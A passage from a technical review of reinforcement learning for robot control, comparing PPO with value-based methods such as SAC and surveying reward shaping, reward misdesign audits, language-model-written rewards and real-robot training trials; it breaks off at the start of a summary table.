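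The opposite view is that a method is worse if it needs an expert to find the faults. PPO learned even with the unreasonable action range, tolerates a crude treatment of time-outs, and adjusts its own learning rate. Correcting the range only took SAC from no learning to a little. The rest of the improvement required a new network, less exploration, longer-lasting noise and multi-step returns, and on humanoids often a distributional critic and some normalisation. These additions address the growth of value errors and the weakness of independent noise at high control rates, which are properties of the algorithms rather than bugs.

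However, PPO's robustness is partly the result of tuning. By 2025, engineers had spent four years adjusting the simulated tasks, reward weights and default settings until PPO worked. If they had started with SAC in 2021, PPO might have looked fragile on the resulting tasks.

A fair test would have people who did not design a repaired recipe apply it unchanged to robots and rewards it has not been tried on. Sabatini and colleagues came close by keeping PPO's rewards across seven robots, as did Kim and colleagues by using one configuration for 25 tasks. Results were worse when others did the testing. FastTD3 often failed or lagged in Kim and colleagues' experiments, including on a walking quadruped, and the AI agent's 100 runs did not fix it for Peschl and colleagues. For walking at a commanded speed, the evidence favours the view that the default failures were mostly repairable and that the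 repairs carry over between robots. Nobody has yet shown a repair that matches PPO at tracking thousands of different movements.

### What training time leaves out

Many of these papers lead with training times in minutes, which are hard to compare. Seo and colleagues used an RTX 4090, Kim and colleagues an RTX 5090, and Sabatini and colleagues an RTX 3090. On an A800, Wu and colleagues trained a G1 to walk in 35 minutes, compared with 55 for FlashSAC. Seo and colleagues reported 15 minutes, but with a different card, simulator, rewards and definition of success.

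Software matters as much. In FastTD3, lower-precision arithmetic and compiled code together sped up training by as much as 70 per cent without changing the algorithm. Wu and colleagues therefore added both to their PPO baseline, which few comparisons do. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning for Keypoint Positioning (2026)* compared complete PPO systems on robots that handle cables and similar objects. One that ran its simulation on the graphics card gathered about 13 times as much experience in the same time as one that ran it on the processor, a gap that can easily hide any difference between learning rules.

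Reported training times usually leave out the time spent finding the settings. Raffin's tuned SAC trains in minutes, but finding its settings took a ten-hour search. That search is worthwhile if the settings then work on six robots, but not if every new task needs its own.

Most of the curves plot return, which is also an imperfect measure of whether a robot is usable. When Seo and colleagues trained FastTD3 on a reward tuned for PPO, the G1 walked with abrupt arm movements that made the policy unfit for a real robot. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait, but PPO trained on the same reward learned slowly and walked too slowly to be useful, so neither reward gives a neutral comparison of the two algorithms.

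Training time in simulation also doesn't predict training time on hardware well. At 50 steps a second, a single robot would need more than 11 days of uninterrupted motion to collect FlashSAC's 50 million steps, and 46 days to collect PPO's 200 million.

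## How much depends on the reward: proofs, audits and surveys

Most of the walking robots described so far learned from rewards with many hand-tuned terms. A sparse reward of 1 point for success would be easier to write, but ordinary Q-learning performs badly with it.

Suppose a robot must take 100 correct steps in a row to reach a goal, and every entry in its Q-table starts at zero. Until the robot first reaches the goal by chance, every training target is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0, so the table does not change. After that first success, the program updates the recorded steps in order, from first to last. Only the last step's entry changes, because only that step earned a reward. On the second sweep, the entry for the step before it changes too. The reward's effect moves back one step per sweep, so it takes 100 sweeps to reach the start, even with a learning rate of 1. With a rate of 0.1, the starting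 value after 100 sweeps is practically zero.

Random replay is slower still. With a million stored steps and batches of 32, a given step is sampled about once every 31,250 updates, so the reward's effect on the value estimates takes about that long to move back one state. At one update per action, the buffer would discard the successful episode after a million actions, when the effect had moved back only about 32 steps. A neural network shortens the delay because raising one state's value also raises the values of similar states. Later successes also help by adding more examples.

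Five-step returns cut the 100 sweeps to 20. PPO carries a reward back further in a single round. With the settings that Sabatini and colleagues used, it collects 24 steps from each robot per round, and a reward on the last step adds about a quarter of its size to the advantage of the action 23 steps earlier. Over longer delays, PPO also needs more rounds for its critic to propagate the value back.

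### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping gives the learner earlier feedback. A lecture at Brown University (2024) gave the example of balancing a pole on a cart. If the only penalty is for a crash, all other states look equally good until the penalty has propagated back to them. With an extra term based on the pole's tilt, the learner finds out much sooner that tipping over is bad.

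Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The engineer gives every state a potential Φ(*s*), a number for how promising it is, and adds this term to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole episode, the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

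Only the potential of the starting state remains. No policy can change where the robot starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. If an episode can end early, for example because the robot falls, the potential of the end state has to be zero. Otherwise the sum would depend on how the episode ended.

Suppose the robot starts 10 metres from its goal, the potential is minus the distance in metres, and the discount is 0.99. Walking one metre per step earns an extra 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09 on the first step, 1.08 on the second, and so on down to 1.00 on the last. After discounting, these add up to 10. A robot that stands still forever earns an extra 0.1 per step, which also adds up to 10 after discounting, so it gains no advantage over the walking robot and misses the reward for arriving.

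Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some task. An engineer can rule this out only by knowing more about the task.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the proof, notes that this potential makes every optimal state value zero in the shaped problem. The immediate shaped reward alone then shows which action is best, so the agent no longer needs a long chain of bootstrapped estimates. In practice, however, the optimal values are unknown, since they are what the agent is trying to learn. Shaping also subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a state, so it does not widen the narrow gaps between actions that fast control produces.

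*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. Suppose one learner starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping reward, while another receives no shaping but starts with Φ(*s*) as the value of every action. In the example above, the first learner's error on its first step is 1.09 − 0 = 1.09. The second learner starts with −10 for the current state and −9 for the next, so its error is 0.99 × (−9) − (−10) = 1.09. Given the same experience, the two tables always change by the same amount. Since most exploration rules depend only on the differences between action values, the two learners behave identically.

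A bad guess can therefore slow learning even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. According to Wiewiora, if the starting values are too low, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because each action the learner tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to untried ones. Starting values of zero are too low when the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, but too high when the reward is −1 per step until then.

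For small problems, Wiewiora advises setting the starting values in the table instead of shaping the reward. An engineer cannot set a neural network's starting values so directly, so shaping may still be useful for continuous states. Potential-based shaping is the safe kind, but robot engineers mostly use other kinds. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most studies of potential-based shaping have used grid worlds and other small systems.

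### A bicycle that rode in circles

Klassen's slides show how unsafe shaping fails. Four states lie in a row before a goal worth 100 points, and each move that doesn't reach the goal loses 1 point. The engineer then adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the learner can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point per round trip. With a potential that rises by 3 from state to state, a move back would lose 4 points, and each round trip would lose 2 points, as it did before the shaping.

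In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem when they used Sarsa, a value-based method, to train a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. At first they rewarded the bicycle for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

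Simulated humanoid robots have exploited similar loopholes. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used SAC to train humanoids to push a package gently to a target. With a reward written by Eureka, a system in which a language model designs rewards, the humanoid threw the package instead.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's own reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. In two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies earned over 75 per cent of the benchmark reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also hand-wrote two simple scripts, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in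 place. These earned about as much reward, so the fault lay in the reward, not the learning algorithm.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They reconstructed the full reward for ten of them, usually by writing to the papers' researchers, because only one paper had described its reward, discount, time step and stopping conditions thoroughly.

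At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or steering straight. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of these 13 were among the ten papers studied in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true objective.

The audit then compared a trip in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher return. For example, if a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 4 points for a collision, then on a 10-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns 5 − 4 = 1 point and staying parked earns 0.

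Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. If a policy completes a trip with probability *p* and otherwise crashes halfway, the break-even point satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

In the example, raising the collision penalty to 100 points gives *p* = 0.905, or one crash per 100 kilometres. With this simple reward, the acceptable distance between crashes in kilometres equals the penalty in points. Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver and still be acceptable. The teenage figure is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers concerned a racing game, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

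Researchers use such lenient penalties because a car that crashes constantly at the start of training may learn from a large penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

### Trial and error

For eight of the ten papers, the researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the reward. All eight had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way.

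Booth and colleagues studied the effects of trial-and-error reward design in a small grid world. The agent has to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

They trained ordinary Q-learning with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did during training. They then changed the discount or the learning rate and ranked them again. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward produced a score between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount of 0.99, but between 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount of 0.8.

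Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. With 107 rewards written by human experts, tau was −0.04 between PPO and double DQN, and 0.25 between PPO and A2C, an older on-policy method. An engineer who tunes a reward for PPO may therefore learn little about how well a value-based method could do. However, small samples and noisy training also push tau towards zero, and this was one small task with six discrete actions.

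Booth and colleagues also gave 30 experts, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could in this grid world. The plain reward, a point for every step without hunger, would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97 per cent shaped it. Of the experts, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task for at least some positions of the food and water. Among the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with one of three standard algorithms.

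The rewards were invalid mainly because most experts scored how good each situation was and forgot that rewards add up over time. One expert gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points per step, even though the ranking of the situations looks reasonable.

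More recent work aims to catch such mistakes before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between behaviours. The measure's reliability depends on the quality of those preferences.

### Twenty terms or fewer than ten

Seo and colleagues write that rewards for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, covering posture, individual joints and foot placement. In Sabatini and colleagues' tables, the reward has 8 or 9 terms for the quadrupeds, 13 for the H1 humanoid and 18 for the G1.

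Some reward terms exist only to correct the side effects of others. If the penalties outweigh the rewards early in training and the robot loses 0.5 points per step, staying upright is worth about −17 points at a discount of 0.97. Falling over at once is then the better choice, so the H1 and G1 rewards include a large penalty for falling.

The FastSAC recipe of Seo and colleagues uses fewer than 10 reward terms. It rewards the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its feet to a set height and staying upright. It penalises extreme joint positions, crossed or twisted feet, a tilted torso and jerky commands. The same terms worked on two humanoids and with FastSAC, FastTD3 and PPO.

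A training setup with a shorter reward does not necessarily use less prior knowledge. The FastSAC recipe also ends an episode when anything but a foot touches the ground, adds mirrored copies of the robot's experience to encourage a symmetrical gait, and gradually strengthens the penalties as the robot learns to stay upright longer. Sabatini and colleagues describe the FastSAC rewards as task-specific engineering.

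### The size of the reward

A reward's weights matter as well as its terms. In the G1 reward, the weights range from 200 for a fall to about 0.0000001 for joint acceleration, which has such a small weight because squared accelerations are very large. The torque penalty is 20 times heavier for the Unitree quadrupeds than for ANYmal.

Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can change what a learner does. Ideally, SAC chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/α), where α is the temperature. Given two actions whose values differ by 1, and an α of 1, SAC picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. With rewards ten times larger, it picks the better one 99.995 per cent of the time and hardly explores. Automatic temperature adjustment compensates, but only gradually. The larger returns may also fall outside the range covered by a distributional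 critic's fixed list of possible returns. PPO implementations usually divide advantages by their standard deviation, which removes the reward scale from the actor's update.

Safe driving makes the scale problem severe. If a car may crash only once in a million kilometres, the simple reward above needs a crash penalty of a million points, while 0.02 seconds of driving at 30 metres per second earns 0.0006. A critic has to predict both on the same scale. Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1, as the Atari program did, would solve the numerical problem, but the penalty for a crash would then be no larger than the reward for a kilometre of progress.

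### Rewards written by language models

Since a reward is usually a short piece of code, language models can write it. In Eureka and similar systems, a model writes several reward functions from a description of the task. The system trains a policy with each and returns the results to the model, which writes improved versions.

The Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues also shows videos of the trained policies to a vision-language model, which evaluates each part of the task separately. GPT-5 wrote the rewards, and every comparison used SAC for learning, so the methods differed mainly in their rewards. On 12 simulated tabletop tasks, the Reward Design Agent averaged 90 per cent success. Both it and Eureka clearly outperformed the benchmark's human-written rewards, including the sparse ones. On four harder humanoid tasks, the human-written rewards mostly failed.

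Part of this gain comes from the search. On each tabletop task, the system trained 20 policies for 50 million steps each and kept the best, while training with a single fixed reward involves no such selection.

The largest comparison so far, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, ran six published systems on 21 simulated tasks. All used the same language model, Claude Opus 5, and most searches trained 40 policies. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate rewards instead of only the best one, did best overall, but the other systems were hard to tell apart. Only four of the 30 design choices tested separately clearly helped, and they were simple, such as summarising the feedback or keeping the policy from the point in training when it earned the most reward.

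Later rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. The rewards did not become more similar to the human-written ones, and similarity to them did not predict success, so many different rewards can evidently work for the same task.

People's judgements of whether a robot had completed its task agreed well with the benchmark score on tabletop tasks (correlation 0.78) but poorly on humanoid tasks (0.26). Only two people, both on the research team, gave the ratings. Still, a system that searches for the highest score will also find the flaws in that score, and the vision-language models that some systems use as judges cannot detect contact forces from video.

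### Does PPO need less help?

PPO is also very sensitive to the reward. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the language model wrote eight rewards that all passed the automatic checks, but after PPO trained with each for a million steps, the success rates ranged from 0 to 89 per cent. The same study used PPO with default settings on its tabletop tasks because a stronger learner solves several of them with almost any sensible reward. How much the reward matters therefore depends on how good the learner is, whether or not it is value-based.

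Results from the grid world of Booth and colleagues weakly suggest that value-based methods gain more from shaping. Among the 107 expert-written rewards, PPO and A2C did best with the plain one, which gives a point per step without hunger, while Double DQN and Q-learning did best with others. This may be because one-step updates spread a sparse reward slowly, but Booth and colleagues did not test that explanation, and the result comes from a single small task.

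The evidence from robots is weaker. Sabatini and colleagues attribute SAC's lead over PPO on the humanoids to denser rewards than the quadrupeds had, but the humanoids also have more joints, which could equally explain the lead. PPO was the slowest of the three algorithms with the short reward of Seo and colleagues, so having fewer reward terms did not put the value-based methods at a disadvantage there.

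When engineers strengthen penalties during training, the rewards stored in a replay buffer go out of date, a problem PPO does not have, but a program can recompute them. LaRes, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reimplements, trains several off-policy learners on different machine-written rewards. The learners share one buffer, and LaRes rescores every stored step under each reward. A buffer also lets a learner train on a rare success many times, which matters most when only success earns a reward. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), many recent robot-learning projects use that kind of reward.

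## Trials on real robots: training time and prior knowledge

Real robots collect experience slowly, so engineers who train directly on hardware often choose value-based methods, which can reuse old data. The robot time they report has fallen from hundreds of hours in 2018 to minutes, but the robots have also received more and different help.

### A door and a bin of objects

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016), Gu, Holly and colleagues trained two robot arms to pull open a door without demonstrations or practice in simulation. Each arm had seven joints, and the policy chose its actions 20 times a second. The researchers used NAF, which restricts the Q-function to a single peak. DDPG did about as well in simulation, but NAF had fewer settings to tune.

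A central computer trained the network at about 100 updates a second while the two arms collected data, so neither arm had to wait for training. After about 2.5 hours the arms could open the door, and the final policy succeeded in all 20 attempts. One arm alone needed well over four hours. In an easier reaching task, a single arm learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy, possibly because the computer was training the network too often on too little data.

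The robot arms first moved about in free space, then began to touch the door handle and sometimes pulled it by accident. Progress then stalled until they could reach the handle consistently. The reward guided them through these stages by increasing as the gripper approached the handle and as the handle and door turned the right way. The program also received the handle's position and the reading of an orientation sensor on the door, and the door always stood in the same place. Gu and colleagues wrote that giving a reward only for success would have made the task substantially harder.

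*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used such a signal for a broader task, in which seven arms learned to pick unfamiliar objects out of a bin. Each arm had one over-the-shoulder camera pointed at the bin. NAF suits this task badly because the Q-value is high for movements towards any of the objects and low for movements into the gaps between them. The researchers also avoided an actor, because actor-critic training was too unstable to tune at this scale. Instead, they searched for the best action with the cross-entropy method, drawing 64 random actions, keeping the best six and repeating the process once. Every decision and every training target therefore took 128 evaluations of the critic, and 1,000 parallel jobs were dedicated to computing targets.

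The arms made 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot hours over four months. Random movements would rarely have picked anything up, so the first data came from a simple hand-written policy that succeeded 15 to 30 per cent of the time. The learned policy took over data collection once it succeeded half the time. An attempt earned 1 point if the arm ended up holding an object above a certain height, and lost 0.05 points for every step.

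The policy grasped new objects 87 per cent of the time when trained only on this stored data. The rate rose to 96 per cent after 28,000 more attempts, which the policy made as it continued to learn. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the extra practice corrected actions the critic had overestimated. An earlier system that planned only the next grasp had reached 78 per cent after 900,000 attempts.

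Small design choices had large effects on the real arms. A version trained on the stored data succeeded 53 per cent of the time using only camera images. Adding two numbers to the state, whether the gripper was open and how high it was, raised this to 70 per cent. Lowering the discount from 0.9 to 0.7, to make the arm finish sooner, cut success from 53 to 28 per cent, while the penalty of 0.05 per step raised it to 63.

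### A quadruped in twenty minutes

In *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022), the A1, a small quadruped with twelve joints, learned to walk in about 20 minutes without simulation. The robot made 20,000 decisions at 20 per second, which took about 17 minutes. The rest of the time went on compiling code, standing the robot up and turning it round. An earlier experiment with SAC had needed 160,000 decisions and two hours to teach walking to the Minitaur, a simpler robot with two motors per leg.

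Much of the gain came from training more on each piece of data. SAC normally updates its critic once per step, but Smith and colleagues updated it 20 times. Repeated updates on the same data tend to make a critic overestimate values, so they added layer normalisation and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. In simulation, SAC with 20 updates per step and neither safeguard needed about 30,000 steps to reach the target speed. Using a large group of critics cut this by about 5,000 steps, as did dropout alone, and layer normalisation alone cut it further.

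The computer had to finish 20 updates in the 0.05 seconds between decisions, or 400 updates a second. A compiled program on a laptop could do 2,400. The researchers' best version in PyTorch, the more common software, was too slow, since it could have supported only 7.5 of the 20 decisions needed each second.

Smith and colleagues also limited each joint to within 0.2 or 0.4 radians (11 or 23 degrees) of a resting pose. In simulation, the same learner made no progress with an unrestricted range, a problem that Raffin later found in massively parallel simulators. On the real robot, they lowered the resting pose because the original one led to more failures. A policy from an earlier project stood the robot up after each fall.

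This allowed a short reward function, which rewarded the robot for moving forward within a range of speeds and penalized it slightly for turning. At first, the program measured speed along the robot's own body, so diving onto its head counted as moving fast. The researchers fixed this by measuring speed along the ground instead.

The A1 learned to walk in all four runs on flat, padded ground, and on a foam mattress, deep bark mulch, a lawn and a sloping trail. It took 20,000 steps, about 7,000 times fewer than the 147 million ANYmal took in simulation, but it only had to walk forward, while ANYmal also learned to climb stairs and follow changing commands.

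### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

Tasks such as inserting a connector usually have a sparse reward, so many teams start with demonstrations, which an off-policy method can reuse like its own experience. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) proposed a simple method called RLPD, which keeps the demonstrations in a second buffer and draws half of every training batch from it and half from the robot's own experience.

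Demonstrations help the critic by letting it sample successful steps more often. With batches of 32, a program with a million stored steps samples a single successful step about once in 31,250 updates. Twenty demonstrations of 100 steps each make a buffer of 2,000 steps. If half of every batch comes from that buffer, the program samples each demonstration step about once in 125 updates, or 250 times as often. Ignoring generalisation by the network, the reward then affects value estimates at the start of a 100-step task after about 12,500 updates instead of three million. PPO cannot reuse demonstrations in this way because it is on-policy.

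Demonstrations mostly contain good actions, so the critic has few examples of bad ones and may overrate them. The robot's own half of the batch corrects this, but only for actions it has tried. RLPD therefore also uses layer normalisation. If ψ(*s*, *a*) is the normalised output of the critic's last hidden layer, scaled to a length of at most 1, and *w* holds the final weights, then

$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^{\top}\mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\| \le \|w\|$$

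where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. An untried action can never receive a value above the length of *w*, however far it lies from the data. The limit can move, because training changes *w*, but the critic can no longer assign an arbitrarily high value to an extreme action. When Ball and colleagues used half-and-half batches without the normalisation, Q-values diverged on complex tasks.

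"Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data" tested RLPD on simulated benchmarks, where it did up to 2.5 times as well as earlier methods. The paper found no single best configuration and recommends that engineers test three choices on each new task: whether to take the minimum of two critics, whether to keep SAC's entropy bonus, and whether to add a layer to the networks.

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran RLPD on a real robot arm in *SERL*. With 20 demonstrations per task, the arm needed 20 minutes of training to learn to insert a component into a circuit board and 31 minutes to learn to press a cable into a clip. Learning to move an object between two bins took 105 minutes because the arm learned two policies, one to move the object and one to put it back, so that nobody had to reset the bins. The final policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each task. Policies trained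 only to imitate 100 demonstrations did much worse, succeeding about a tenth as often on the circuit board task.

Luo and colleagues describe SERL as an out-of-the-box package, but it includes a lot of engineering. Its vision network is pretrained on photographs. The policy sets a target ten times a second, and a separate controller running 1,000 times a second limits how far the target can be from the arm's actual position. This reduces the force on fragile pins without restricting the policy to tiny steps. The system also records the arm's position relative to where it started, so that a policy still works when the target moves.

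For the circuit board task, SERL determined success from the arm's known position. For the other tasks, it trained a classifier to recognise success in camera images. A learner can exploit such a classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1 per cent of frames as successes, independently each time, a failed attempt of 50 frames would earn a reward about 40 per cent of the time. One remedy in SERL is to add every state the policy visits to the classifier's examples of failure and retrain the classifier as the robot learns.

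### Corrections while the robot practises

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended SERL so that a person could take over during training. In this system, HIL-SERL, an operator watches the robot and steers it with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to do something it cannot undo. The corrections go into both the demonstration buffer and the buffer of the robot's own experience, while the robot's own actions before and after each correction go only into the latter. The critic therefore learns from initial demonstrations of a good path from the start and from corrections that add good actions in the places where the robot goes wrong.

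In the HIL-SERL trials, each task began with about five minutes of collecting images for the success classifier and 20 to 30 demonstrations. The tasks included inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and a car dashboard, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt, which took 6. On 12 tasks, the final policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 attempts. Imitation learning, usually with a similar amount of human help, had an average success rate of about 50 per cent. Its successful attempts took an average of 9.6 seconds, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. A discount below 1 rewards finishing early, while imitation learning copies the person's pace.

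On three tasks, the researchers removed the human data step by step. The success rates in per cent were:

| Task | No human data | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | HIL-SERL | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 0 | 48 | 100 | 29 |
| Car dashboard | 0 | 0 | 100 | 41 |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0 | 100 | 100 | 46 |

The value-based learner failed completely without human data, which is the clearest real-robot evidence that success depended on prior knowledge. On the dashboard task, even 200 demonstrations were not enough, and imitating the human demonstrator worked better than learning values.

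Corrections can also harm the critic. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this leads to overestimated values and unstable training, especially early on. The critic presumably learns to assign high values to states from which the robot would fail on its own. Short, specific corrections worked better.

The gripper has its own critic, trained like DQN to choose between opening, closing and staying still. With two grippers, the critic chooses among nine combinations. The researchers found this easier than approximating an on-off choice with a continuous action, so one robot used both approaches that earlier experiments had compared.

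They also measured how much the critic's values changed when they added random noise to the robot's action. In the memory card task, the values changed most in the states the robot learned to pass through on its way to the slot, and the differences between states became clearer with training. Fast control produces very small differences between actions, but this may therefore matter less at ten decisions a second in a task where a slight tilt of the card means failure.

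*ReF-HIL (2026)* builds on this approach by shaping the critic around the actions people choose. It compares its method with HIL-SERL on five tasks, using a different make of arm and again starting from 20 demonstrations.

### When practice undoes pretraining

Another way to save robot time is to train in simulation first and let the robot continue learning on hardware. *What Matters for Sim-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 real training runs of this kind on three machines. A Franka arm had to find a cube with a camera, grasp it and lift it. A Unitree Go1 quadruped had to follow speed commands. A small remote-controlled race car, which received commands 60 times a second, had to park at a given spot as quickly as possible. The learning algorithm was SAC with a large critic network, and each experiment had three runs.

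All three policies worked in simulation but did worse on hardware. The arm found the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its parking spot because its simulator modelled skidding poorly. The researchers had deliberately trained the Go1 on a narrow range of speeds to leave it something to learn. PPO policies with networks of the same size did as well as SAC in simulation and also lost much of their performance on the real machines, so SAC did not cause the drop.

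Continuing to train with ordinary SAC settings could make the robots worse than before, an effect known as the "downward spiral". As and colleagues explain it with a bound that goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002). Let π₀ be the pretrained policy, πₙ the policy after *n* rounds of practice and *J* the expected return. Then

$$J(\pi_N)-J(\pi_0)\;\ge\;\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{n+1}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(A^{\pi_n}(s_t,a_t)-2\,|\epsilon(s_t,a_t)|\Big)\right]$$

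Here *A* is the advantage of the new policy's actions over the old policy's, and ε is the critic's error. The error counts twice because the critic can overestimate the value of the chosen action and underestimate the value of the best one.

Suppose the discount is 0.99 and a round of practice yields an advantage of 0.1 per step, or 10 points in total. If the critic's error is 0.03 per step, the bound subtracts 6 points and still guarantees a gain of 4. If the error is 0.08, the bound subtracts 16, so the policy could get worse by as much as 6. The risk is especially high for a well-pretrained policy, because it has little left to gain and even small errors can outweigh the improvement.

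The errors also compound. On the real machine, the policy reaches states that the simulator never produced, where the critic's estimates are mostly guesses. Those states enter the replay buffer, the critic overvalues some of them, and the actor moves towards those, so the next round of practice visits even less familiar states. In a simulated version of the race car with slightly wrong physics, the critic of ordinary SAC overestimated the value of a large share of the new experience, and the car's performance collapsed. With the remedies below, most errors stayed only slightly above zero.

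The bound is a lower limit, so a large error removes the guarantee of improvement but does not prove that performance will fall. Evidence of a fall had to come from the experiments.

The first remedy is to keep old data and mix it with new experience in training batches, as in RLPD, but with the old share starting at half and shrinking to zero. Otherwise, data from a simulator with the wrong physics would eventually limit the policy's performance. In one experiment, each robot trained four times in succession, and every run after the first also used the data from the earlier runs. All three robots learned faster and more reliably as the data accumulated. Keeping the simulator's data also stabilised the arm and the car, even without other preparation. Starting with a larger share of new data made learning faster but less stable.

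An engineer who no longer has the old data can use a warm start, in which the robot runs the pretrained policy and stores the results before further training. As and colleagues did this for 20 episodes on the arm and five each on the quadruped and the car. Without it, performance dropped substantially on the quadruped and the car, while the arm learned well either way.

The third remedy, and the only one that all three robots needed, is to change the actor more slowly than the critic. The researchers updated the actor once for every 20 critic updates and lowered its learning rate. When they updated both networks equally often with a shared learning rate, none of the robots improved, even after a warm start.

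The real-robot comparison changed both the frequency of actor updates and the learning rate. Simulated tests on four robots varied them separately, and training became more stable as actor updates became less frequent. TD3 behaved similarly, and its default of one actor update for every two critic updates was not enough to keep training stable when the physics changed.

Because As and colleagues give most of these effects as learning curves, it is hard to attach a success rate to each remedy. With all the remedies in place, the arm reached almost perfect success in about ten minutes, including resets and sending data over the internet. The car parked faster and more precisely after 20 attempts, which is less than a minute and a half of driving at 60 commands a second.

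The study also lists mistakes that silently ruined training during development. One was loading the pretrained critic without its target network, so the critic began learning from the wrong targets. Another was forgetting to restore SAC's temperature, which changes during pretraining. A third was restoring the networks but not the optimiser's internal state. Any of these could make a sound method appear to fail.

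### Large pretrained policies

Many robotics labs now start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. These models learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they come with a policy but usually no critic. Value-based learning then has to train a critic from scratch while the policy is already good, which is an extreme version of the situation that starts the downward spiral.

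One answer is to keep imitating while learning values. *Semantics-to-Contact (2026)* describes two such methods that involve human corrections. ConRFT combines imitation with Q-learning so that it needs less data, and HAPO uses people's interventions to steer the model away from poor movements. Imitation limits how far the policy can drift from movements a person has shown, so the critic mostly has to rank actions close to those. This makes the search over actions easier, but the policy still has to prefer high-valued ones.

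*Semantics-to-Contact* criticises these systems because reinforcement learning still has to learn the whole task at once, including parts a simpler method could handle, such as approaching an object. The systems also do not explicitly deal with changes in what the camera sees.

Luo and colleagues suggested two further ways to connect the approaches. One is to train many specialist policies with HIL-SERL, then train a large model on their successful attempts. The other is to pretrain a critic on many tasks and robots, so that learning a new task would not start with an untrained critic.

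### What the hours bought

| System | Supplied in advance or during training | Robot time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
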